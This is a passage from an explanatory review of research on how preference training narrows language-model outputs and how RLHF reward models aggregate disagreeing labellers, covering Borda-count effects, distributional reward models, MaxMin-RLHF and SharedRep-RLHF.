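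The two papers also disagree about one example. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the responses seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. In a set of responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The second cluster mostly disappears, so the responses look more concentrated than Jiang and colleagues described. But time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

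The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious. It describes the clusters as regions that stand out in a two-dimensional plot, and notes that the random pairs are not a baseline for responses to the same request. It also leaves open why the models are alike. Jiang and colleagues did not compare training stages, and overlaps in the models' training could also explain the similarity.

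### A simulated crowd

A model that gives different answers to the same question could be behaving like a group of people who disagree or like one person who can't decide. Murthy, Ullman and Hu used two psychology experiments to distinguish these possibilities in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024).

In the first, human participants saw a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and picked the colour they most associated with it from 88 options. They did this twice for each word. If everyone shared the same vague association, one person's two choices would differ as much as two people's choices do. In fact people agreed with themselves more than with each other. Murthy and colleagues measure diversity by the gap between those two differences:

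d = average over people of |difference within the person − difference between people| / √2

If every member of a group wavers between answers in the same way, the group scores close to zero, however varied the answers are. The human participants scored 15.82 on a scale that measures how different colours look from one another.

Murthy and colleagues used the models to simulate 150 participants and asked about 199 words. To try to make the participants differ, they either raised the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, or started the prompt with a persona's race, gender, home town, age and occupation. They also tried unrelated sentences and scrambled words as controls.

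The second experiment asked which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that a population has more than one concept of a word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians.

None of the ten models came near human diversity in these experiments, and the models with preference training were generally less diverse than their counterparts without it. These results are a warning to researchers who want to replace survey participants with simulated ones, but they are weaker evidence about RLHF. In four of the five pairs of models, the preferences came from AI systems, and in three of those four, the two models came from different developers. The fifth pair compared Llama 2's base model with Llama 2 Chat, so, like Ryan and colleagues'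 comparison, it can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The cleanest comparison is between Tülu 2 before and after DPO.

### Labellers who like the familiar

The possible causes discussed so far are the training method and the examples in supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues point to the labellers. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If labellers do too, they will tend to choose the more typical of two equally good answers, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. Even a reward model that learns perfectly from the labellers' choices will learn this bias.

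They treat the reward as a sum:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's true quality, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. The middle term measures how typical the response is by the probability the reference model assigns to it. If α is positive, labellers score typical responses higher than their quality justifies.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people on average rated the more probable response as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 when GLM 4.5 did.

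This test assumes that two equally correct responses are equally good, but one may be clearer or more complete, and raters asked about helpfulness should prefer it. If clear writing also tends to be predictable, some of α reflects good judgement rather than bias.

The effect on the policy follows from the optimum derived earlier, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Substituting the sum for r gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_true/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_ref(y|x))

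The noise term has disappeared because it is the same for every response to a prompt. The last factor is π_ref raised to the power α/β, so

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose that coffee and tea are equally good answers, and the reference model suggests coffee 60% of the time. Without typicality bias, the trained policy would do the same. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, so the odds for coffee rise from 1.5:1 to 1.5^6.7:1, or about 15:1, and the policy suggests coffee 94% of the time. Coffee is favoured because it is more common in the text the reference model learned from. This differs from majority bias, since the labellers could be evenly divided in their real tastes.

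The 94% figure is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The two are the same for a one-word answer but very different for a poem, so the estimate doesn't show how strongly the bias sharpens real outputs.

The larger difficulty is that typicality bias works through comparisons, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't use. In Zhang and colleagues' own figures for Tülu 3, the preference stage accounts for less than a third of the loss of variety. They accept that supervised fine-tuning also narrows the range of answers, so typicality bias is a plausible contributor but hardly the fundamental cause they present it as.

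### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, called verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests, such as the most typical joke when asked for one. When asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, it should give a set that resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining text.

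In creative writing, this prompting method raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompts. After DPO, Tülu 3's diversity score was 10.8% with the ordinary prompt and around 30% with this method, which recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Human raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and their ratings rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems.

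Asking for probabilities may not matter much. A plain request for several jokes scored 2.93 without them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions a model covers when it generates up to 100 answers. GPT-4o covered 92.8% when the prompt just asked for all the answers, 87.2% when the same kind of prompt also asked for probabilities, and 77.6% with the original wording of verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, adding probabilities to the plain prompt raised coverage by about one point.

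Whichever wording works best, the result bears on a disagreement about whether anything short of retraining can help. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made at inference time, when the model is already in use, cannot fix the problem alone. But the change they tested was stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered, which made them less accurate and no more varied. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues, however, found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. These findings are consistent if the model still has other answers but rarely gives them in response to a plain request. When nearly all the probability is on one answer, a different sampling method still mostly returns that answer, whereas a new prompt changes the probabilities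 themselves.

As with any steerable model, people benefit only if they know to ask for variety. The variety they get also reflects the training text. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for American states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. Those frequencies are the right target for imitating the web, but a model meant to reflect how a population divides on abortion needs survey data from that population.

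### Varied wording, one opinion

Most of these studies measure how much texts differ, which is a poor guide to whether they express different views. A model that recommends only coffee, in a hundred phrasings, would do well on a count of distinct phrases. In story writing, the Olmo 3 Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A count of distinct phrases would have shown an improvement.

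Measures of meaning can err in the other direction, by understating the variety of views. An essay for the death penalty and an essay against it share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may well be close. The similarities that Schaeffer and colleagues found between responses with different ideas suggest this is a real risk. On the PRISM prompts, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity, yet the NLI classifier still found more contradictions than agreements between its answers. For Instruct, the contradictions no longer outnumbered the agreements. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think was taking different sides or was merely inconsistent. They warn that a model can keep a wide spread of outputs while losing whole viewpoints, or look collapsed while keeping the viewpoints that matter.

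A fall in diversity is a reason to look for lost minority views, but it doesn't establish that any are missing. Establishing that requires sorting the answers by the position they take and comparing the result with what people think. Jiang and colleagues collected some of the data needed for this. For 50 of their requests, they had 25 people compare each of ten pairs of responses, 12,500 judgements in all, and people often disagreed about which response was better. Scores from reward models and other automated judges tracked the average human rating less well on the responses that divided people most. We should expect some of this even from a good judge, because average ratings tend to be close together when opinion is divided, and small errors can then reverse their order. The 25 people also saw only model-written responses, so the data can't show which other answers they would have preferred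 to all of these.

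## A reward model trained on people who disagree

A reward model has to give each response one score without information about who judged it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's training data.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises American high-school students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, financial aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the reward model gives the information a low score. Leaving it out makes the chatbot slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money. The hidden context here is family income, but it could also be the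 day of the week or the instructions a labeller was following. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term for random inconsistency in a person's judgements as well as for real differences of opinion.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

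The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any pair of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions. Labellers compare only a few responses to each prompt, and the reward model has to generalise from those to responses that nobody has judged. The theorem describes what the method tends towards, and a particular reward model may depart from it.

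A survey, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a short version of the proof. Training raises the score r(y) if people prefer y more often than the reward model predicts, and lowers it if they prefer y less often. At the best fit the two balance:

average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average over y′ of P(y beats y′)

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y), provided that a response compared with itself counts as half a win. Since σ is an increasing function, a higher reward means a higher left-hand side. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF.

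*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model, also follows the Borda order when it has enough data. Responses with the highest Borda counts gain the most probability relative to the reference model.

### A majority's first choice can lose

Suppose that 51% of people rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and the same majority prefers A to C, which makes A the Condorcet winner. To get the Borda counts, give each response two points for a first place and one for a second. Per 100 voters, A gets 51 × 2 = 102 points, B gets 51 + 49 × 2 = 149, and C gets 49. (Dividing by 200 turns the points into the chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative.)

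The table also shows the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards, with A's reward set to zero, and the optimal policy when the reference model gives all three responses equal probability.

| Response | Ranked first by | Points | Reward | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 102 | 0 | 29% | under 0.1% |
| B | 49% | 149 | 0.71 | 58% | 99.9% |
| C | 0% | 49 | −0.80 | 13% | under 0.1% |

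With a weak penalty, the policy almost never gives the response that most people like best. The rewards imply that B beats A in 67% of comparisons, although only 49% of people prefer B to A. No set of three scores can give B both a narrow loss to A and a unanimous win over C, so the fit overestimates how often B beats A and underestimates how often it beats C.

Averaging people's comparisons is therefore not the same as majority rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods agree when there are only two responses, because each response's Borda count is then its share of the vote. So the 51/49 case of coffee and tea doesn't generalize to choices among three or more responses.

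B is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 49% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, and mention the usual criticism that this rewards bland answers. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the criticism with an example in which one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries both have a higher average reward across users than medium ones, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, although they win only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative.

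The pooled reward can also rank a response first when another response has both majority support and a higher average value. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, response a has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response b has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and response c has a value of 2 for everybody. Response a wins every pairwise vote and has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for b. But the pooled reward ranks b first because b has a slightly higher Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57, as it loses to c less often than a does. The method underweights the large benefit of a because comparisons record which response someone prefers but not by how much.

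Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with a small example that no method can recover average benefit from such comparisons alone. Response a is worth 0 to everyone, while b is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, so b is better on average. If b were worth 1 and −3 instead, people would make the same choices, but a would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if people's values differ from the average only by random noise that follows the same distribution for every response, pooling their comparisons usually produces rewards that rank responses by average value.

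Which responses labellers see also affects the result. In the A, B, C example, A has the highest Borda count if labellers compare only A and B. If A and B appear equally often, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 2% of the responses in the comparisons, although nobody ranks C first. Shirali and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in another example and stress that more data doesn't fix it. They also analysed a survey in which Pew asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They didn't train a reward model on the poll, but estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from survey answers under an assumed model of choice. With these rewards, the third of the four options had the highest Borda count, though it was no group's favourite. A moderate change in how often each option appeared as an alternative put a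 different option first.

Labellers can also exploit the rule. If the 51 supporters of A falsely ranked C above B, A would win with 102 points, against 100 for C and 98 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who know how training works have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

When several people judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's verdict. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of pairwise majority votes they win. A then comes first, with two wins to B's one, but its 51 to 49 wins are now recorded as unanimous. With only two responses, coffee and tea, the best-fitting gap would rise from 0.04 to infinity, and the Kullback–Leibler penalty could no longer keep tea in the policy's answers.

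### Noise or disagreement

A 70/30 split can mean that 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, or that everyone is 70% sure that A is better. The gap between the rewards for A and B is the same in both cases. But a model that always answers A fails the same 30% of its users every time in the first case, and no particular group of users in the second.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no analysis of anonymous two-way choices can separate these cases, however many choices there are. It adds the possibility that some people have no preference and guess because the form requires an answer. The table shows three populations that each produce a 70/30 split.

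| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% firmly prefer A, 30% firmly prefer B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% firmly prefer A, 60% guess | 42% | 30% | 60% |

The first column, which is all that ordinary preference data contain, is the same throughout. Asking the same person twice reveals the difference. Murthy and colleagues used the same idea when they had people choose colours twice. Saravanan and colleagues give an exact formula:

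disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

A choice of A scores +1 and a choice of B scores −1. Each person's score is averaged over many repetitions, and τ is the variance of those averages across people. It is 0.84 for the first population, zero for the second and 0.24 for the third. The last column comes from a "no preference" button. Developers need both the repetitions and the button to tell all such populations apart.

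The formula assumes that people answer afresh the second time. Someone who remembers their first answer and wants to be consistent will seem to have a firmer preference than they do. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data, so we don't yet know how well the method works with real labellers. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) also criticise RLHF and DPO for relying on two-way comparisons and often assuming that all annotators have the same preferences.

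*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual human judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which together contain about 22,000 pairs of responses, each judged by several annotators. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs. Length was the most common reason for disagreement, and contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Errors in a response contributed to 14% and 24%.

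They conclude that most disagreement reflects people's tastes rather than mistakes. That seems plausible, but they inferred the reasons from the text of the responses, and no annotator judged the same pair twice. Some annotators may prefer short answers one day and long ones the next.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also checked whether reward models give smaller gaps to disputed pairs, as they should if they preserve the split in opinion. They measured the chance that a seriously disputed pair has a smaller gap than a pair on which people agreed, so a score of 0.5 means that the gaps carry no information about disagreement. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on pairs they hadn't seen in training. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label made no real difference. The small gap that a close vote produces in theory therefore did not carry over to new responses.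 A policy trained with these reward models would be pushed toward one side as strongly on disputed pairs as on undisputed ones.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to make the reward model output a range of scores for each response instead of one. They call this distributional preference learning. In the simpler version, the reward model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which describe a normal distribution. The chance that a beats b is then

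P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the second version the reward model spreads its probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Either way, training maximises the probability of the choices that labellers actually made, as in ordinary reward modelling.

A single 70/30 split can't determine both the means and the spreads. It fits a difference in means of 0.52 if the square root in the formula equals 1, or a difference of 1.05 if the square root equals 2. Estimating both means and spreads takes many comparisons. If a response often beats strong rivals and often loses to weak ones, a wide spread fits its record better than any single score. But a wide spread may mean that people disagree about the response or that each of them wavers, because hidden context includes both. The method can therefore flag a response as contested, but it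 can't show which of the two produced a 70/30 split.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. When the two sets are pooled, the labeller's criterion becomes a known case of hidden context. In the original data, however, a reward model could often predict the criterion from the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke harmful replies. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The researchers thus partly created the conflict they tested, and GPT-3.5's labels agreed with the human ones only 63% of the time when both used the same criterion.

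They trained versions of Llama 2 7B as reward models and tested them on 187 jailbreak prompts, designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules. Each prompt came with a safe reply and a harmful one. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful reply, and how often it agreed with people about which of two replies to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. The "cautious" rows rank replies by the 1st percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean.

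| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

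Learning a spread reduced harmful choices only when the models ranked replies cautiously. When they ranked replies by mean score, both versions preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard reward model did. With caution, the ten-score version's harmful choices fell from 60 to 25 out of 187, compared with 47 for the standard model trained on the same data. Caution helped because harmful replies tended to have wide spreads, being helpful by one criterion and harmful by the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these rewards, so the results describe only the reward models' rankings.

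The conflict was also visible in the spreads across the data as a whole. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread around each one. For the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the ten-score version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

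Caution is a sensible response to one of the test prompts, a request for the best tools to cut down a stop sign, but it is less suitable for protecting minority views. A reply that a minority loves and everyone else dislikes also has a wide spread of scores, so a cautious reward model would lower its score further. Knowing that opinion is divided helps only if developers then decide what to do for the people on each side. For example, they could give each group its own reward model.

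The original mean-and-variance method did poorly when Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on real disagreements. It agreed with annotators' choices 53.3% of the time on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.3% and 68.3% for a standard reward model. On a disagreement test, which measures how well a model separates disputed pairs from agreed ones, it scored 0.55 and 0.57, only a little better than chance. Their own variant, which also learns from ties and from how strongly people preferred a response, matched the standard reward model's accuracy and scored 0.62 and 0.58 on the disagreement test. A version that predicts the full range of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are too low for developers to rely on a reward model alone to find the questions that divide people.

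### Sixty simulated raters

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried separating the groups before learning any rewards. They programmed 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise responses of 20 to 35 words, another detailed ones of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal ones of 40 to 60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time and made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts.

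A pooled reward model learned from three quarters of the raters and predicted the choices of the rest. The alternative used a separate reward model for each of three clusters of raters. An algorithm formed the clusters based on the content and length of the responses that raters had preferred. The clusters only partly matched the programmed groups.

| Group | Pooled reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
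| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The pooled reward's overall accuracy was 46.9%, below the 50% expected from coin flips. The test used only about 240 comparisons, so this result is consistent with a reward model that had learned nothing useful about new raters. When three groups of equal size want incompatible things, their comparisons can largely cancel out. Separate rewards raised accuracy for every group and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

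Gopinadh and colleagues interpret the result as a majority dominating two minorities, and label Mode 1 the majority. But all three groups had 20 raters, each of whom judged between 15 and 18 prompts, so no group was a majority in the ordinary sense. Group size therefore can't explain why the pooled reward suited Mode 1 best. Chance may be part of the explanation, since there were only around 80 test comparisons per group. Gopinadh and colleagues also call the setting "noise-free", although the raters went against their own group's preference 15% to 20% of the time.

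This small simulation shows that if people fall into a few groups with stable, conflicting tastes, one pooled reward can serve them all badly, and separate rewards can do better even when the sorting is imperfect. It can't show that real labellers form such groups, because the researchers wrote the groups into the program. Making the groups disagree about length was realistic, since length was the most common source of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The simulation also can't show how much a chatbot's users would gain, because Gopinadh and colleagues didn't train a policy. A developer who wanted to use separate rewards would first need to know enough about each new user to choose the right one.

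## Raising the reward of the worst-off group

A developer who can't tell which group a user belongs to has to train one model for everybody and decide what it should do when the groups' rewards conflict. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model for whichever group is currently doing worst. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

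### What a single reward costs a group

Chakraborty and colleagues first prove that a pooled reward misrepresents groups whose preferences differ markedly from the others'. They measure how far two groups differ by the total variation distance between their choices. For one pair of responses, this is the difference between the shares of each group that choose the first response. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other choose coffee over tea, the distance is 0.8. If the coffee group makes 80% of the comparisons, coffee wins 74% of them (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%), and a reward model that fits the pooled data predicts that rate. It is 16 percentage points from the coffee group's own rate and 64 from the tea group's.

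With two groups, the distance between a group's choices and the pooled ones is always ε(1 − η), where ε is the distance between the groups and η is the group's share of the data. For the tea group that is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The theorem carries this mismatch through to the policy. It concerns the *alignment gap*, which compares two policies by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. The gap is the score of the best policy for that group less the score of the policy trained on the pooled reward. The result is

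alignment gap ≥ λ · ε(1 − η) / (64 · β² · L · D²)

where β is the KL weight. The other constants describe the models. D is an upper limit on the length of the vectors that represent prompts and responses in the reward model, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from those vectors, and L is one divided by a lower limit on the probability the policy gives to any response.

With three or more groups, ε is the group's distance from some comparison group, minus the largest distance between that comparison group and any remaining group. If three groups choose coffee 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, ε is 0.4 for each outer group but negative for the middle one, so the theorem doesn't apply to the middle group. The result depends on how unusual a group's preferences are, as well as how few people hold them.

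The proof has three steps. First, the pooled reward implies choice probabilities that differ from the group's own by at least ε(1 − η). Second, choice probabilities change at a limited rate with the reward model's parameters, so the pooled parameters must also differ from the group's. Third, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so different rewards lead to different policies. For a single prompt, the derivation of that optimum also gives the exact gap, β · KL(π_pooled ‖ π_group). In the coffee and tea example, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives both drinks equal probability, the gap is 0.10 for the coffee group and 1.16 for the tea group.

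The published bound should contain [ε(1 − η)]² instead of the larger ε(1 − η), because the last step of the proof squares the difference in parameters. The proof also assumes that one Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the pooled choices exactly, which isn't always possible with three or more responses. For long texts, some responses have almost no probability, which makes L extremely large and the bound close to zero. The bound then shows that a gap exists but gives almost no information about its size.

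Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. But when two groups want different things, any single policy must fall short of the ideal for at least one of them, so their own method, which also trains a single policy, can only change who bears the loss.

### Finding the groups and training for the lowest

The developer needs comparisons labelled by who made them and has to choose the number of groups in advance. MaxMin-RLHF then learns the groups and their rewards by expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some information is missing. Here, the missing information is which group each person belongs to.

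1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. For each person, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that person's choices. Assign the person to the group whose reward model gives the highest product.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons made by the people now assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Estimate every group's expected reward under the current policy, less the KL penalty, and find the lowest.
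5. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to raise that group's reward, then return to step 4.

Step 2 works only if each person judges several pairs. Suppose one reward model gives each of a person's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.5. After one comparison, the person's choice is only 1.4 times as likely under the first model as under the second, but after ten, the choices are about 29 times as likely. In steps 4 and 5, if raising one group's reward leaves another group worst off, training switches to that other group at the next update.

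### Results on small models in 2024

The first experiment used GPT-2, a very small model that was old by 2024, to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF with a pooled reward produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The experiment shows that training on a pooled reward can miss a response that would please everyone. But this is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible, so it doesn't test what happens when one group's gain is another's loss.

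The second experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with more opposed tastes. GPT-4 simulated the users' choices, following instructions such as preferring answers that a young child could understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could. Each group had 30 users for training and 10 for testing. Expectation-maximisation sorted all the users into the correct groups after four rounds. Real people would probably be harder to sort, because every simulated user in a group followed the same one-sentence instruction.

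Chakraborty and colleagues also trained pooled reward models on the simple-versus-expert data with different mixtures of users. With equal numbers, the reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of choices by users who wanted simple answers and 70.4% by those who wanted expert ones. When the simple-answer group was twice as large, accuracy for the expert-answer group fell to 48.8%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, well below chance. Most of the drop had therefore occurred by a ratio of two to one.

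The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's standard, preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. When the two groups in a pair differ in size, the larger is listed first.

| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Detailed | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
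| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% | 52.1% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 46.7% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the ten-to-one models by 10 to 15 points for the smaller groups, without visibly lowering win rates for the larger ones. But it apparently learned its rewards from 60 users split evenly between the groups, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row. There it leads by 0.8 to 8 points, and only one of the six leads exceeds 3. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so the sampling error on each win rate is around 7 points. Much of the apparent benefit may come from balanced data, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when little of the data comes from the minority.

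### When the worst-off group has little data

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities, and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20% before the two groups' scores came close. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone, so the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, its reward model learns from 100 examples, and the bound on its error is ten times what the full dataset would allow. Training then optimizes the policy for a reward that doesn't match what the minority wants.

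Their remedy assumes that groups share some tastes. A reward model already turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers. SharedRep-RLHF adds a layer, trained on everybody's comparisons, that condenses this list into a few scores for traits, perhaps brevity or correctness. Each group's reward is a weighted average of those scores:

r_u(x,y) = w_u1 · t_1(x,y) + … + w_uK · t_K(x,y)

Here t_1 to t_K are the trait scores and w_u1 to w_uK are group u's weights, which add up to one. If the reward model has already learned what a concise answer looks like from the majority's comparisons, it doesn't have to learn this again from a small group's comparisons. The policy is then trained to raise the reward of the worst-off group as before, with an additional penalty for uncertainty about the rewards.

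Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound under which every group's error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. As stated, this can't be right for very small groups, because a group that made no comparisons would have unknown weights however much data the others supplied. Sharing reduces how much the method must learn from the small group, but the method still needs that group's own comparisons to learn its weights and any trait that no other group cares about.

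The main tests used simulated groups with a trait in common. In the film-review test, the majority valued only brevity, while the minority gave 30% weight to brevity and 70% to positive sentiment. The other test used school mathematics problems. Both groups gave 20% weight to correctness, but the majority gave the rest to brevity and the minority to Socratic explanation, which uses guiding questions. The policy models were GPT-2 for reviews and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math for mathematics. The table shows the minority's average score by its own standard.

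| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. SharedRep-RLHF came closer to these scores than MaxMin-RLHF in every review test and for the three smallest minorities in mathematics. MaxMin-RLHF did better in mathematics with minorities of 15% and 20%, although Mukherjee and colleagues describe SharedRep-RLHF as dominating there. The reversal makes sense because a group with enough data of its own gains less from sharing and may do worse if its tastes have to fit common traits. It is harder to explain why MaxMin-RLHF did worse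 with a 5% minority than with a 1% one, or why SharedRep-RLHF did slightly worse in mathematics as the minority grew. Differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern.

A poor estimate of the minority's reward can hurt the majority too. In the review test with a 1% minority, the majority scored 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.693 under SharedRep-RLHF, according to the extended version by Mukherjee and colleagues.

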